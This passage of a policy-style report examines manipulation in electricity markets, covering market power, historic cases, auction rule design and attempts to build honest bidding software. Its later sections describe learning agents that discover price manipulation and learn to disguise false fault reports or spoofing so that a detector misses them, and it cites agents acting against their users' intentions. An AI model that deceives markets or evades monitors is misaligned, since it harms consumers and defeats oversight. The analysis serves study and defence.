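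Forward contracts also limit the sellers' gains. In a market with many such contracts, multiplying the price rise by all the electricity consumed, as in the three-firm example, therefore overstates the immediate transfer.

Short spikes can still be expensive for anyone without this protection. Australia's wholesale price limit is A$23,200 per MWh, or A$23.20 per kWh. At that price, a household paying the wholesale rate with no cap would spend about A$46 to run a two-kilowatt heater for an hour. Small retailers are exposed too. Companies told the AER that credit limits and the cash deposits required for exchange trading made forward contracts harder to use. A retailer that also owns power stations is better protected, because its generators earn more when its retail arm pays more.

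NESO recovers the cost of undeserved flexibility payments through a charge on electricity suppliers, which include it in their tariffs. In the earlier example, a home with a raised baseline collected an extra £3 per event. If 100,000 homes did this, the extra payments would come to £300,000, or about a penny for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households, and less once businesses had paid their share. Over twenty events in a year, each of these homes would collect an extra £60 and every household would pay about 20p. Such gaming could last partly because few people would complain about 20p.

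### Which households lose?

Homes with a battery, an electric car or a heat pump can most easily raise their baselines. Edgar's *Household Energy Flexibility*, a September 2026 policy paper for the British consumer organisation Which?, points out that richer households own more of this equipment. Undeserved payments would therefore tend to move money from poorer households to richer ones.

Payments earned honestly are also uneven. Which? estimates from an Ofgem survey that the households with the most potential can shift about 10% of their electricity use to other times, while a quarter of households can shift only 0.1% on average. For a home that uses 2,700 kWh a year, that is 270 kWh versus less than 3 kWh. If each shifted kilowatt-hour saves 15p, the first home saves about £40 a year and the second about 40p. The real gap is probably wider, because homes with electric cars use more electricity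 to begin with.

Equipment is only part of the explanation. Michael Fell of University College London, one of the experts Which? commissioned, uses the term "flexibility capital" for everything that lets a household take part, including its daily routine, who lives there and how confident they are with technology. Edgar highlights homes that use a lot of electricity and could shift some of it, but have a prepayment meter or a broken smart meter. These homes would be easier to help than those with nothing to shift.

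Software could widen the gap without deceiving anyone. The UK government, in its September 2026 vision for AI in the energy system, describes an optimiser that keeps choosing areas where many homes have smart meters and connected devices, because flexibility is easy to measure there. Other areas would consistently miss out, even though nobody designed the system to exclude them. The effect would build up through many small decisions, so there might be no single event to investigate or challenge.

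This risk is hypothetical, and there is an argument for letting the optimiser choose where to buy flexibility. If it buys the cheapest it can find, the grid costs less to run, and even households that sell nothing may get lower bills. Making it buy elsewhere could cancel some of that saving. But Britain isn't set up to find out how much of the saving reaches the households left out. Edgar notes that the government's latest flexibility plan includes no measure of which types of households take part or how it affects them.

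### California, 2000–2001

Electricity prices in California would have risen in 2000 even if every seller had behaved competitively, because demand was growing, a dry year had reduced hydropower and natural gas had become expensive. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, separated these causes from market power by estimating what the price would have been if no seller had tried to raise it.

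California's wholesale electricity spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. "Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market" attributes 21% of the increase to higher production costs, 20% to the extra profit that cheaper plants would have made in a competitive market, and the remaining 59%, or about $4.1 billion, to market power.

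That figure includes any profit from high offers and idle plants, whether or not the seller lied. Some traders did mislead the operator. The energy company Enron overstated its customers' demand in the day-ahead schedule so that it could sell the surplus in real time at a higher price, a scheme its traders called "Fat Boy". In "Death Star", it scheduled electricity around a loop and collected payments for relieving congestion without putting any power onto the grid or taking any off.

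The $4.1 billion depends on how well the researchers could estimate a competitive price. The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan objected that models of this kind leave out start-up times and other limits on power stations, which can make a plant look as if it was withholding power when it wasn't. A broader estimate, in Weare's *The California Electricity Crisis* (2003), put the total cost at $40 billion to $45 billion, about 3.5% of the state's annual output. That includes blackouts and slower growth, and much of it would have no connection with manipulation.

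Who bore the higher prices during the crisis also depended on the retail tariff. In San Diego, where retail prices already followed the wholesale market, bills roughly doubled within months before the state capped them. Customers of the two larger utilities had frozen rates, so the companies took the losses, and one of them, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. By then the state had begun buying electricity for the utilities' customers, who repaid its borrowing through a surcharge that lasted until 2020.

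### A €15,000 offer in Austria

A much smaller case came to light in November 2026. According to *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* ("Fraud worth millions on the Austrian power exchange"; Groll, 2026), the Austrian grid operator APG had too much electricity on its network one day about two years earlier and needed companies to turn down power stations or switch on batteries. It received too few offers, so it had to accept the last one available, at €15,000 per MWh. Every other accepted provider received the same price, whatever it had asked for, and the episode cost APG about €5 million.

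APG reported the case to the Austrian energy regulator, E-Control. The regulator alleges that the company behind the last offer made it with abusive intent, that its plan for delivering the service was "not completely fulfillable" and that the flexibility it described "de facto did not exist". APG had to get help from abroad to balance the grid. E-Control also found that the company had broken registration rules. It fined the company €200,000 and said the amount was modest because the company had a clean record and cooperated. The fine is not yet final.

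Neither E-Control nor APG has named the company, Groll reports no response from it, and nobody has blamed an algorithm. The fine is 4% of the €5 million total cost, but most of that money may have gone to providers that did nothing wrong, so comparing the two figures is little help in judging whether the offer was profitable.

APG added the €5 million cost to its network charges, which customers pay through their bills. That is about 55 cents per resident of Austria. At €15,000 per MWh, it buys only about 333 MWh, roughly what a mid-sized power station produces in an hour. If the allegations are true, customers paid for a false offer and the grid lacked protection that its operator had counted on.

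### Influence and abuse in Australia

Australian batteries now set the wholesale price much more often than they used to. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) counts times when a battery set the price by charging as well as by selling.

| Region and time of day | Share of time in 2021 | Share of time in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland, all hours | about 1% | 16.3% |
| Queensland, 4 to 9 p.m. | about 1% | 25.5% |
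| Victoria, 4 to 9 p.m. | 2% | 27% |
| Victoria, 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 2% | 12% |

RenewEconomy's *Home batteries v AI-collusion* cites a price of A$478 per MWh set by batteries selling power in June 2024, nearly double the previous year's price and three times the price set by gas plants.

Neither figure is evidence of abuse. Batteries wait to sell until electricity is expensive, so we would expect the prices they set to be high on average. If a gas plant would have set a price of A$600 and a battery undercut it at A$478, the battery saved customers money. The prices batteries set also fell in late 2025 and early 2026, as more batteries competed.

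A comparison of seven batteries in New South Wales is more suggestive. Two were standalone, meaning their owners had no other power stations, and five belonged to companies whose batteries made up less than a quarter of their capacity. When supplies were tightest in 2025, the standalone batteries offered 60% of their capacity below the market price, while the others offered only 35%. A company with other power stations gains more from a high price, so it has more reason to hold a battery back. But it may also keep the battery in reserve in case one of those stations fails. The AER leaves both explanations open. With only two standalone batteries, one owner's habits could also account for much of the difference. The pattern was similar in Victoria but less clear in Queensland and South Australia.

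In the clearest recent case of sellers driving up Australian electricity prices, coal plants revised their offers for commercial reasons between early May and early August 2024. Prices in New South Wales stayed so high that they triggered an emergency price cap, which lasted from 8 to 15 May. The regulator does not estimate what this cost consumers or attribute it to automated bidding. Across the whole market, it found no sign of sustained market power.

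### The Bank of England's warnings

Financial regulators also worry about harm that requires no lying or collusion. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI trading agents could make a crisis worse if they responded to the same events in similar ways (Breeden, 2026). If many agents sell after a fall in prices, their sales push prices down further, which may cause more selling.

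The Bank of England's concern about AI grew during 2026. In March, its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) said that risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". Jonathan Hall, a committee member, added collusion to these risks in November (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cited recent incidents in which agents had acted against their developers' or users' intentions. The committee expects this risk to grow as agents, alone or in groups, take on more complex work with less human involvement.

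These warnings are about what could happen, and the Bank has not measured any losses from such agents. Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 46% of financial firms had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank is running simulated markets to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the tests will focus on sell-offs during market stress.

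Herding could also occur in electricity markets. If thousands of batteries respond to the same low price by charging at once, they may push the price up or overload a local line. The UK government imagines a similar case, in which hundreds of agents react to one signal and cause a local price anomaly that nobody can trace to a single decision. But the Bank's evidence concerns the stability of financial markets, so we can't use it to estimate how much electricity customers might lose.

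### How much of the harm comes from learning agents?

No measured harm in power markets can yet be attributed to learning agents. The nearest estimate is Eschenbaum's A$5.5 million a year for Australian batteries that share bidding software, or about 55 cents for each of the roughly 10 million homes and businesses in that market. Even this may not count, because the software may not be a learning agent. Better evidence that pricing software raises margins in a real market comes from German petrol stations.

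Simulated price increases show what certain agents do under certain rules, so they can't replace the missing estimates of real-world harm. Multiplying them by a country's electricity use would produce a large number with little meaning.

We would also expect a total of zero if harm existed but nobody could identify it. Firms generally don't publish whether their software learns, and the same high offer could come from a trader, an optimiser or a reinforcement learner. The AER says the growth in revised offers makes its monitoring much harder.

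The number of bids is a poor guide to harm. Of the 79 million bids in Australia's market in 2025, 68 million were for services that keep the grid's frequency stable, and the cost of those services was the lowest since 2016. Coal, gas, hydro and the other older technologies accounted for fewer than a tenth of all bids, yet coal plants caused the price rises of 2024.

### What automated bidding and flexibility save

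Batteries make monitoring harder, but they have also helped to lower prices. The AER credits them with part of the fall in evening prices in 2025 and with bringing more competition to frequency services. Competition has also affected what battery operators pay for electricity. In early 2024, operators required payment to charge for 90% of the charging capacity they offered. Two years later, that share had fallen to 68%.

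Some of the savings are due to software, though nobody has separated these from the savings due to the batteries themselves. A battery can sell energy and ten frequency services, and the right price for each may change every five minutes, which is hard for a person to track. The AEMC expects automated bidding to make decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent. It also argues that new companies can enter the market more easily if they need fewer staff to trade.

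The UK government cites analysis suggesting that current uses of AI across the whole energy sector, not just in bidding, could save up to $170 billion a year worldwide by 2030. Flexible demand could also save money, because a country that can move consumption out of the evening needs fewer power stations and lines. The government wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand by 2030, compared with 1.6 GW in 2024.

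Savings on this scale could easily exceed the losses measured so far, so removing the software altogether could cost customers more than the manipulation does. But the savings don't justify the losses. The fairer comparison is with automated bidding and honest offers, which would leave customers better off still.

Flexibility may also make manipulation less profitable. RenewEconomy reports the AEMC's argument that home batteries could disrupt collusion by supplying more electricity whenever prices jump. But this depends on who controls the home batteries, since software that also bids for large batteries may be less likely to undercut them.

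## Which market rules make honest bidding pay?

In the three-firm market, firm A earns €600 by offering at cost and €3,450 by offering one of its units at €89, so a program rewarded for profit will learn to offer that unit at €89. Under an incentive-compatible rule, a participant does best by reporting its private information truthfully. Such a rule exists for electricity auctions, but it is expensive, and groups of firms can exploit it. Operators mostly rely on factors that make withholding less profitable, such as sales agreed in advance, limits on suspicious offers, and customers who use less when prices rise.

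### Paying sellers for what they save

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule pays each seller what its presence saves the others. Sellers make offers as usual, and the operator picks the cheapest combination. To find A's payment, the operator repeats the calculation without A:

payment to A = cost of meeting demand without A − cost of the other sellers' output with A

Both costs are calculated from the offers. Without A, B would produce 50 MWh for €1,500 and C would produce 50 MWh for €4,500, for a total of €6,000. With A in the market, B produces only 40 MWh, for €1,200, and C produces nothing. A receives the difference, €4,800. It spends €1,200 on production and keeps €3,600.

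| What A does | A's profit at a uniform price | VCG payment to A | A's production cost | A's profit under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers honestly | €600 | €4,800 | €1,200 | €3,600 |
| Shuts one unit | €2,100 | €2,700 | €600 | €2,100 |
| Offers one unit at €89 | €3,450 | €4,500 | €1,000 | €3,500 |

If A shuts a unit, B and C spend another €2,100 to replace it, and A's payment falls by that amount. More generally, A's profit under this rule equals €6,000 minus the true cost of all the electricity produced. A can't change the €6,000, so it earns the most when the total cost is lowest, and an honest offer lets the operator minimize that cost. The same argument works whatever B and C offer.

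B receives €3,600, because C would have to replace its 40 MWh at €90. The operator therefore pays €8,400 in total, compared with €3,000 at the honest uniform price. But A wouldn't offer honestly under uniform pricing. When it asks €89, consumers pay €8,900, so the VCG rule is slightly cheaper for them and wastes no fuel. A still has market power under the VCG rule, but it is paid so much for being hard to replace that it has no need to withhold anything.

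The calculation also requires that other sellers can replace each seller's output. When demand is 120 MW, A and B can't meet it without C, so the operator has to assign a cost to a blackout. If it uses €1,000 per MWh of unmet demand, C receives €10,000 for 10 MWh that cost it €900 to produce.

### Collusion, false names and missing money

C sells nothing when demand is 100 MW, yet its offer determines most of what A and B receive. If C raised its offer from €90 to €200, it would still sell nothing, but the total payment would rise from €8,400 to €18,300. A and B could pay C to do this, though C would gain nothing from it otherwise.

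A single firm can also pretend to be several. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) includes an example in which one bidder enters under two names and collects $600 for each. To see how this can work, suppose the operator needs 60 MW and firm D offers it only as a single block for its cost of €1,000. Firm E could supply it from two 30 MW units that cost €600 each, so E loses if it bids honestly. But if E registers the units as separate companies and each bids €100, both win. If either unit were absent, the operator would have to pay D €1,000, so each unit receives €1,000 minus the other's €100 bid, or €900. E collects €1,800, makes a €600 profit, and displaces a cheaper plant.

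Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, explain that the VCG rule is safe from such tricks only under conditions that power grids generally don't meet. They propose payments that leave no group of sellers able to offer the operator a better deal. In the example, D would supply everything for €1,000, so E's two companies could not collect more than that between them, and the trick would lose money. But a single seller can again gain by overstating its costs, by at most the difference between its VCG payment and its payment under the new rule. In simple markets, ordinary local prices also leave no group able to offer a better deal, and they still let A withhold.

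Karaca and Kamgarpour compare total payments under three rules, using the offers from one week of Switzerland's 2014 auctions for standby capacity. The total is 2.293 million Swiss francs if each seller receives what it asked for, 2.437 million under their rule and 2.529 million under VCG. The 10% gap between the first and last figures probably overstates the extra cost of a rule that rewards honest bidding. The offers come from an auction that paid sellers what they asked, so sellers had to ask for more than their costs to make a profit. Under VCG they would have had reason to ask for less.

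An operator can charge consumers for the extra payments as long as they have to buy whatever the price. When buyers also report how much they value electricity, the operator may pay out more than it collects. Suppose a buyer values a megawatt-hour at €100 and a seller can produce it for €40. Under VCG, the buyer pays only the €40 that its purchase costs others, and the seller receives the €100 that its sale is worth to others, so the operator loses €60. Charging the buyer more for reporting a higher value would give it a reason to understate that value.

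The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no market rule can guarantee four things at once: all worthwhile trades happen, honest bidding always pays, nobody loses by taking part, and the operator needs no subsidy. On a small simulated grid, Karaca and Kamgarpour found that the operator had a shortfall of $34.80 under VCG and a surplus of $2.80 with local prices. The theorem matters more as batteries and flexible households, which both buy and sell, join the market.

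### Would a learning program discover that honesty pays?

A truthful rule might not produce truthful bids if the bidders have to learn by experience. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the VCG rule for a single item. Each bidder used a program that gives every possible bid a weight and raises the weights of bids that would have done well.

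In one simulation, the item was worth 1 to the first bidder and 0.5 to the second, so honest bids would have produced a price of 0.5. The first program soon learned to bid above 0.5. The second never bid more than the item was worth to it, so from then on all its bids lost and earned zero, and it had no way to learn that 0.5 was better than 0.1. Its bids stayed spread out, and the average price was about 0.27.

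This gives people a reason to lie to their own software. A user who values the item at 0.4 would always lose to a rival who values it at 0.5. If the user tells the program the value is 1, the program always wins and pays about 0.27 on average.

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, prove that the problem extends to truthful auctions without randomness when the winning program learns at least as fast as the losing one. Their remedy is to let lower bidders win occasionally, so that their programs can learn that honest bids earn more. Because this sometimes gives the item to the wrong bidder, they suggest using the random auction only until the programs have learned and then switching to the ordinary one. The seller's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of auctions with a switch, compared with the three-quarters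 power under one fixed rule. For a million auctions, that is about 1,000 compared with 32,000, before constant factors.

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that similar programs do learn to bid honestly in second-price and VCG auctions if the item's value to each bidder keeps changing and the programs explore enough at the start. Aggarwal and colleagues also cite experiments in which Q-learning programs bid honestly in second-price auctions but colluded in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. For the programs that Kolumbus and Nisan studied, however, first-price auctions gave users no reason to lie to their software. The best rule may therefore depend on the learning method, which the operator doesn't choose.

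In a VCG power auction, nothing would lead C's program to settle on its honest offer of €90 when demand is 100 MW, because it earns nothing from any offer above €30. If its offers ended up spread evenly between €90 and a €1,000 limit, A and B together would receive an average of €49,350 an hour instead of €8,400. Busier hours wouldn't teach the program to offer €90 either, because at 120 MW the operator needs C whatever price it offers. The program would learn to offer honestly only if C often competed with plants whose costs were close to its own.

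### Selling electricity in advance

A forward contract can make honest bidding profitable in an ordinary uniform-price auction. Suppose A has already sold 50 MWh for this hour at €30. If the auction price is higher, A has to pay the buyer the difference on those 50 MWh.

| | A offers honestly | A shuts one unit | A offers one unit at €89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction price | €30 | €90 | €89 |
| Profit from the auction | €600 | €2,100 | €3,450 |
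| Payment on the contract | €0 | −€3,000 | −€2,950 |
| A's total profit | €600 | −€900 | €500 |

A now receives €30 for 50 MWh whatever the auction price. If it asks €89 for one unit, it sells exactly 50 MWh, so it gains nothing from the higher price and loses the €10 profit on each of the 10 MWh it no longer sells. If it shuts the unit, it produces only 30 MWh and in effect has to buy the other 20 at €90. A contract for more than 25 MWh makes the shutdown unprofitable, but the contract must cover more than 48 MWh, most of A's output, to make the €89 offer unprofitable.

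The contract price doesn't affect this comparison, because A receives it either way, but it does affect bills. Buyers who expect A to push the price to €89 might agree to pay €80 in advance. A would then offer honestly, run its cheap units and still earn €3,100. The contract would prevent the waste, but consumers would still bear much of the cost of A's market power.

A might sign a contract at €30 because of competition from other firms. In *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (1993), Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila modelled two firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that has sold in advance produces more, because a lower market price hurts it less. Its rival sees this and produces less. Each firm therefore wants to sell in advance to take sales from the other, but when both do so, total output rises and both earn less. If each firm's cost is €20, and demand falls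 steadily to zero as the price rises to €80, one round of advance sales lowers the price from €40 to €32. More rounds bring it closer to €20. This result requires firms to know about each other's contracts.

Day-ahead sales work like short forward contracts. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, generators had already sold their day-ahead output at a settled price, and the balancing price applied only to changes from that schedule. This may have helped keep their balancing offers close to cost, but Pan and colleagues did not test this effect separately from the risk of losing sales to rivals.

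### Price limits and corrected offers

The bluntest rule limits all offers. In the three-firm market, a limit of €50 would stop A from asking €89, but C would lose money whenever it ran, and without C any demand above 110 MW would cause a blackout. A limit of €100 would keep C in the market but have no effect on A. In the British simulation by Kell and colleagues, a low limit could restrain even a very large learner, but a limit has to be high enough to cover the costs of the most expensive plant the system needs.

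A price limit can also give sellers a price to aim for. AEMC staff say Australia's limit makes collusion less rewarding, but they also describe how American credit card companies drifted towards a ceiling above the competitive level.

Many operators therefore correct individual offers. They first test whether a seller is likely to have market power, for instance because it is pivotal or sits behind a full transmission line. If the seller fails the test and its offer is well above its estimated cost, the operator replaces the offer with that estimate plus a margin. With a 10% margin, A's €89 offer would become €22 and the price would return to €30. But A would pass a test that checks only whether a supplier is pivotal.

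*Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method* (Yu, Liu and Price, 2010) tested such a rule on 23 generators that used Q-learning in a model of California's grid. The operator first ran the auction without the limits on lines where it suspected weak competition, then ran it again with every limit in force. A generator that had to produce more in the second run was relieving a bottleneck, so it might have few rivals. If it had asked for more than its cost plus 10%, the operator lowered its offer to that level.

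| Compared with honest offers | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments | +9.7% | +2% |
| Production costs | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| Profit of the largest unit | +47.9% | no gain |

The rule also lowered the markups that two large generators in the same area learned to favour on one high-demand day, from 12% and 8% to 8% and 4%. Yu and colleagues call this suppressing "implicit collusion". But they did not check whether either generator punished the other for cutting its price, so each may simply have been using its own market power.

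The test was easier than a real market because the generators could add no more than 16% to their costs and could not hide capacity, and the operator knew every plant's true cost. Correcting A's offer wouldn't stop A from reporting a false fault. An operator that relies on cost estimates also gives sellers a reason to exaggerate their fuel costs. Batteries are the hardest case because if the operator cut a battery's €90 offer to the €30 it had paid to charge, the battery might sell everything at noon and be empty in the evening.

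In further runs, five retailers owned some of the generators but needed to buy about twice as much electricity as those generators could produce. On busy days, their bidding programs learned to charge smaller markups over cost than independent generators did, because a high price would cost the retailers more than it earned them. Like a forward contract, owning generators this way encourages lower bids only while the firm buys at least as much as it sells.

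### Customers who use less when prices rise

A can ask €89 partly because consumers buy 100 MW at any price. Suppose customers who want 40 MW would rather switch off than pay more than €50 per MWh. If A asks €89 for all its output, it sells only 10 MW and earns €690. It earns more, €1,450, by asking €49 for one unit, and customers who can't switch off also benefit from the lower price. But if only 20 MW is flexible, A can still earn €2,070 by selling 30 MW at €89, and customers who can't switch off have to pay that price.

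In *Capacity Withholding in Restructured Wholesale Power Markets*, Li and Tesfatsion (2009) tested flexible demand against five learning generators on a five-node grid. The table gives average daily earnings after 100 simulated days.

| Share of potential demand that responds to price | All five generators | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | $1,628,000 | $1,238,000 |
| 20% | $414,000 | $177,000 |
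| 40% | $236,000 | $52,000 |
| 60% | $162,000 | $18,000 |
| 100% | $68,000 | $3,000 |

Generator 3 benefited most from fixed demand because it was on the customers' side of a transmission line that was often full. With more flexible demand, a generator that asked too high a price risked losing its sales to a cheaper one.

Making the first fifth of demand flexible cut generators' total earnings by three-quarters. However, flexible customers also bought less electricity, which would have reduced honest generators' earnings too, and the study doesn't separate this effect from the fall in market power. The researchers had also tuned the learning programs for fixed demand, and with different settings the programs might have earned more when customers were flexible.

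Sellers of flexibility can cause the congestion they are paid to relieve, as aggregators did by charging batteries in simulations by Pan and colleagues. Once the operator excluded this extra charging when calculating how much relief it needed, the practice mostly disappeared and the aggregators' earnings fell sharply.

### How much data should a market publish?

AEMC staff advise Australia to publish only what sellers need to bid efficiently. Most households can't respond to five-minute wholesale data, so the main users are the sellers, who can use it to predict one another's offers. The staff say, purely as an illustration, that the operator could delay publishing past bids and prices, or publish data only for the transmission limits currently affecting the market.

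There is also a good case for publishing market data. A plant like C that takes three hours to start needs a price forecast to decide whether to run. A newcomer needs past prices to decide where to build, whereas a company with many power stations can learn a lot from its own meters. Outsiders also use the data to catch misconduct. Eschenbaum could look for coordination between Australian batteries only because the market publishes their bids.

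Secrecy might not prevent high prices anyway. The generators simulated by Yu and colleagues learned to bid above their costs without seeing rivals' past bids, and the four generators on the seven-node grid saw only local prices and their own results. A firm can also notice when it loses sales, and published demand figures would help it tell a rival's price cut from a fall in demand.

The most useful compromise is probably to publish forecasts immediately and each firm's bids some weeks later. Researchers could still examine the bids, but a firm's bidding program could not confirm which rival had undercut it until they were published. The delay would be less useful against firms that share bidding software, since their provider may already have their bids.

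### Electric cars and honest deadlines

Small participants also have private information, such as when they need their cars. Suppose a street's power line can charge one car at a time and each car takes an hour. Ana has to leave at 7 p.m., and charging is worth €2 to her. Ben is leaving at 8 p.m., and charging is worth €5 to him. If both are honest, Ana charges from 6 to 7 and Ben from 7 to 8. If charging slots are free, Ben might claim he also has to leave at 7, just to have his battery full sooner.

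Under the VCG rule, each driver pays what their presence costs the others. If Ben is honest about when he is leaving, he pays nothing for his slot, because Ana still gets hers. If he claims to be leaving at 7, he takes Ana's only chance to charge and pays €2. He also has no reason to claim a later departure, because the operator might not charge his car before he leaves.

This no longer works if other drivers can arrive unexpectedly. Suppose a third driver may turn up at 7, needing to leave at 8 and willing to pay €6. If Ben had reported his deadline honestly, he would lose his slot to this driver. If the chance of this is above 40%, he is better off claiming an early deadline and paying the €2. The operator could instead guarantee Ben a charge by 8 in return for an honest deadline, but it would then have to turn the third driver away, even though that driver values the slot more.

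The doctoral thesis *Agent Interactions & Mechanisms in Markets with Uncertainties* (Methenitis, 2020) considers a related problem, in which owners of electric cars and other flexible equipment have to prepare in advance to be able to help at the last minute. It proposes payments that encourage owners both to prepare and to respond. Owners and the retailer can both expect to benefit on average, though an owner might still lose out on a particular day.

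### Paying for accurate forecasts

A scoring rule pays people according to how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. For example, an aggregator could report the chance that its customers' demand will exceed 10 MW this evening and receive

payment = €10 − €10 × (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if demand exceeds 10 MW and 0 if it doesn't. If the aggregator believes the chance is 70%, it expects to receive €7.90 if it forecasts 70%, €7.50 if it forecasts 50%, and €7.00 if it forecasts 100%. An honest forecast has the highest expected payment whatever the aggregator believes.

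Penalties for inaccuracy can also make exaggeration harmless. The aggregator described earlier wanted the operator to count on 10 MW more than it could supply, so its exact figures were useless when misreporting carried no penalty. If the operator checked the meters afterwards and penalized errors, the aggregator would have to weigh the penalty against its wish for a higher count. If an error in its report hurt it as much as an equally large gap between the operator's count and its preferred figure, it would do best to exaggerate by exactly 10 MW, even if it knew that the operator would subtract 10. An aggregator with 50 MW would report 60, and the operator would correctly count on 50.

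The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from overstating certainty. If claiming to be certain would win the aggregator a €50 contract, losing 90 cents on the forecast wouldn't deter it. A household or company can also make its forecast come true by wasting electricity, a weakness that declared baselines share.

Methenitis also proposes a "risk-sharing tariff", under which customers choose what share of their retailer's balancing costs to bear. A household with a regular routine would rarely cause much imbalance, so it could accept a large share in return for a cheaper tariff, while an unpredictable household would prefer a small share. From these choices, the retailer learns something about how predictable each customer is, and customers have a reason to become more predictable.

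### Training the rules against the bidders

Researchers can let software adjust a market rule while bidders learn to exploit it, instead of proving that the rule works. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets*, Levy, Segev and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated system operator to set prices and schedule power stations while a simulated battery owner learned when to buy and sell.

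In the experiment, a learning operator relied more on expensive standby power than one that scheduled enough generation to meet the demand forecast. Charging more per unit for larger purchases reduced the use of standby power, but the battery raised total demand. The battery owner traded at the operator's prices and reported no costs, so it had nothing to lie about. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether software can find rules that make honesty pay.

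Grid planners can use the same approach. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* keeps the power lines fixed while generators learn to bid, and uses the results to choose which lines to build. A new line may bring in competitors and make withholding less profitable, and this method can account for that benefit, which a simple cost calculation would miss.

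A rule can look better than it is if the bidders learn badly. Pan and colleagues simulated a market for standby capacity in which no generator could gain more than £0.08 million a day by raising its own offer, but all 66 generators together would have earned an extra £9.05 million a day if they had all raised their offers to £150 per MWh. The learning bidders gained only £0.56 million to £3.69 million, because none could discover the larger gain alone. Generators that shared an owner or a software provider might find it.

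Xu and colleagues' test, which retrains one bidder while the others stay the same, would also miss this joint gain. Designers could add a test in which several bidders train as if they had one owner. They would also need to let the bidders report false faults and register under several names, because a simulation can only reveal tricks that the bidders are able to try.

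## Can agents be built and tested to bid honestly?

Firm A could make its bidding program honest without waiting for new market rules. In the three-firm example, the firm would then earn €600 an hour instead of €3,450. Its designers can change the program's reward, restrict what it can do, and test it before it trades. These measures help in simulations, but a program that still gains from misleading others may find a way around them.

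### Penalties and limits

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* treats accidental manipulation as a case of reward misspecification, in which the agent's score leaves out something the designer cares about. An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever a detector flags manipulation.

Suppose the program can offer honestly or report a false fault. The penalty is €5,000, and the detector catches half of all false reports. For €200, the program can run the unit unevenly beforehand so that the fault looks real, which cuts the chance of detection to 10%.

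| What the program does | Profit | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers honestly | €600 | €0 | €600 |
| Reports a false fault | €2,100 | €2,500 | −€400 |
| Reports a false fault and disguises it | €1,900 | €500 | €1,400 |

The penalty stops crude lies, but the program learns to disguise its false reports, which it had no reason to do before. A penalty above €13,000 would make honest reporting more profitable again, but it would also make it more expensive each time a genuine fault is mistaken for a false report.

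This kind of concealment has appeared in simulations. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent trained against a detector learned to disguise its orders as market making, the ordinary practice of offering to both buy and sell.

Designers can do better when a claim is plainly true or false. In a simulator, they know whether the unit works, so they can penalise every false report, even a well-disguised one. They lose that advantage if the program keeps learning in the real market. Penalising false reports also doesn't help with the €89 offer, which contains no false statement.

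Hard limits avoid the detection problem by removing options. A could add a separate filter that caps every offer at the documented fuel cost plus 10%, or €22. But with only this limit, the program would earn most by shutting down a unit, which costs consumers slightly more than the €89 offer and wastes more fuel. A would therefore also need to make the program offer every unit that sensors show is working, and let only engineers report faults.

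A battery's owner has no fuel bills to support its offers, but could save the price forecast behind each one so that an auditor could check whether the offer matches the forecast. The auditor would still need some way to tell whether the forecast was honest or chosen to justify the offer.

### A trader trained not to spoof

Byrd tried both penalties and limits in a simulated stock market. The market had ten fast traders that predicted prices from the list of open orders, which made them easy to spoof, and 1,000 others that traded on their own estimates of the stock's value. Byrd first trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 actions, using a hand-written spoofing program as the example.

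A Q-learning agent rewarded only for profit learned to spoof by itself. Byrd compared it with three other agents. The first earned less reward from a profitable trade the more its actions resembled spoofing, according to a spoofing detector. The second ran the detector before each action, which made it less likely to choose actions that would resemble spoofing. The third could buy and sell but not cancel orders, so it couldn't spoof.

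| Agent | Detector's average score (0 to 1) | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily loss of each order-book trader, except the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Steered away from suspicious actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |

Byrd concludes that the two guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof. The last column gives some reason to doubt this, because the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the agent that couldn't spoof. The guided agents may have used their extra freedom legitimately, as Byrd suggests, or they may have misled other traders in ways the detector didn't recognise. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because Byrd in effect defines spoofing as a high detector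 score. Byrd does acknowledge that such guidance can only prevent what the detector recognises.

### Removing the reason to mislead

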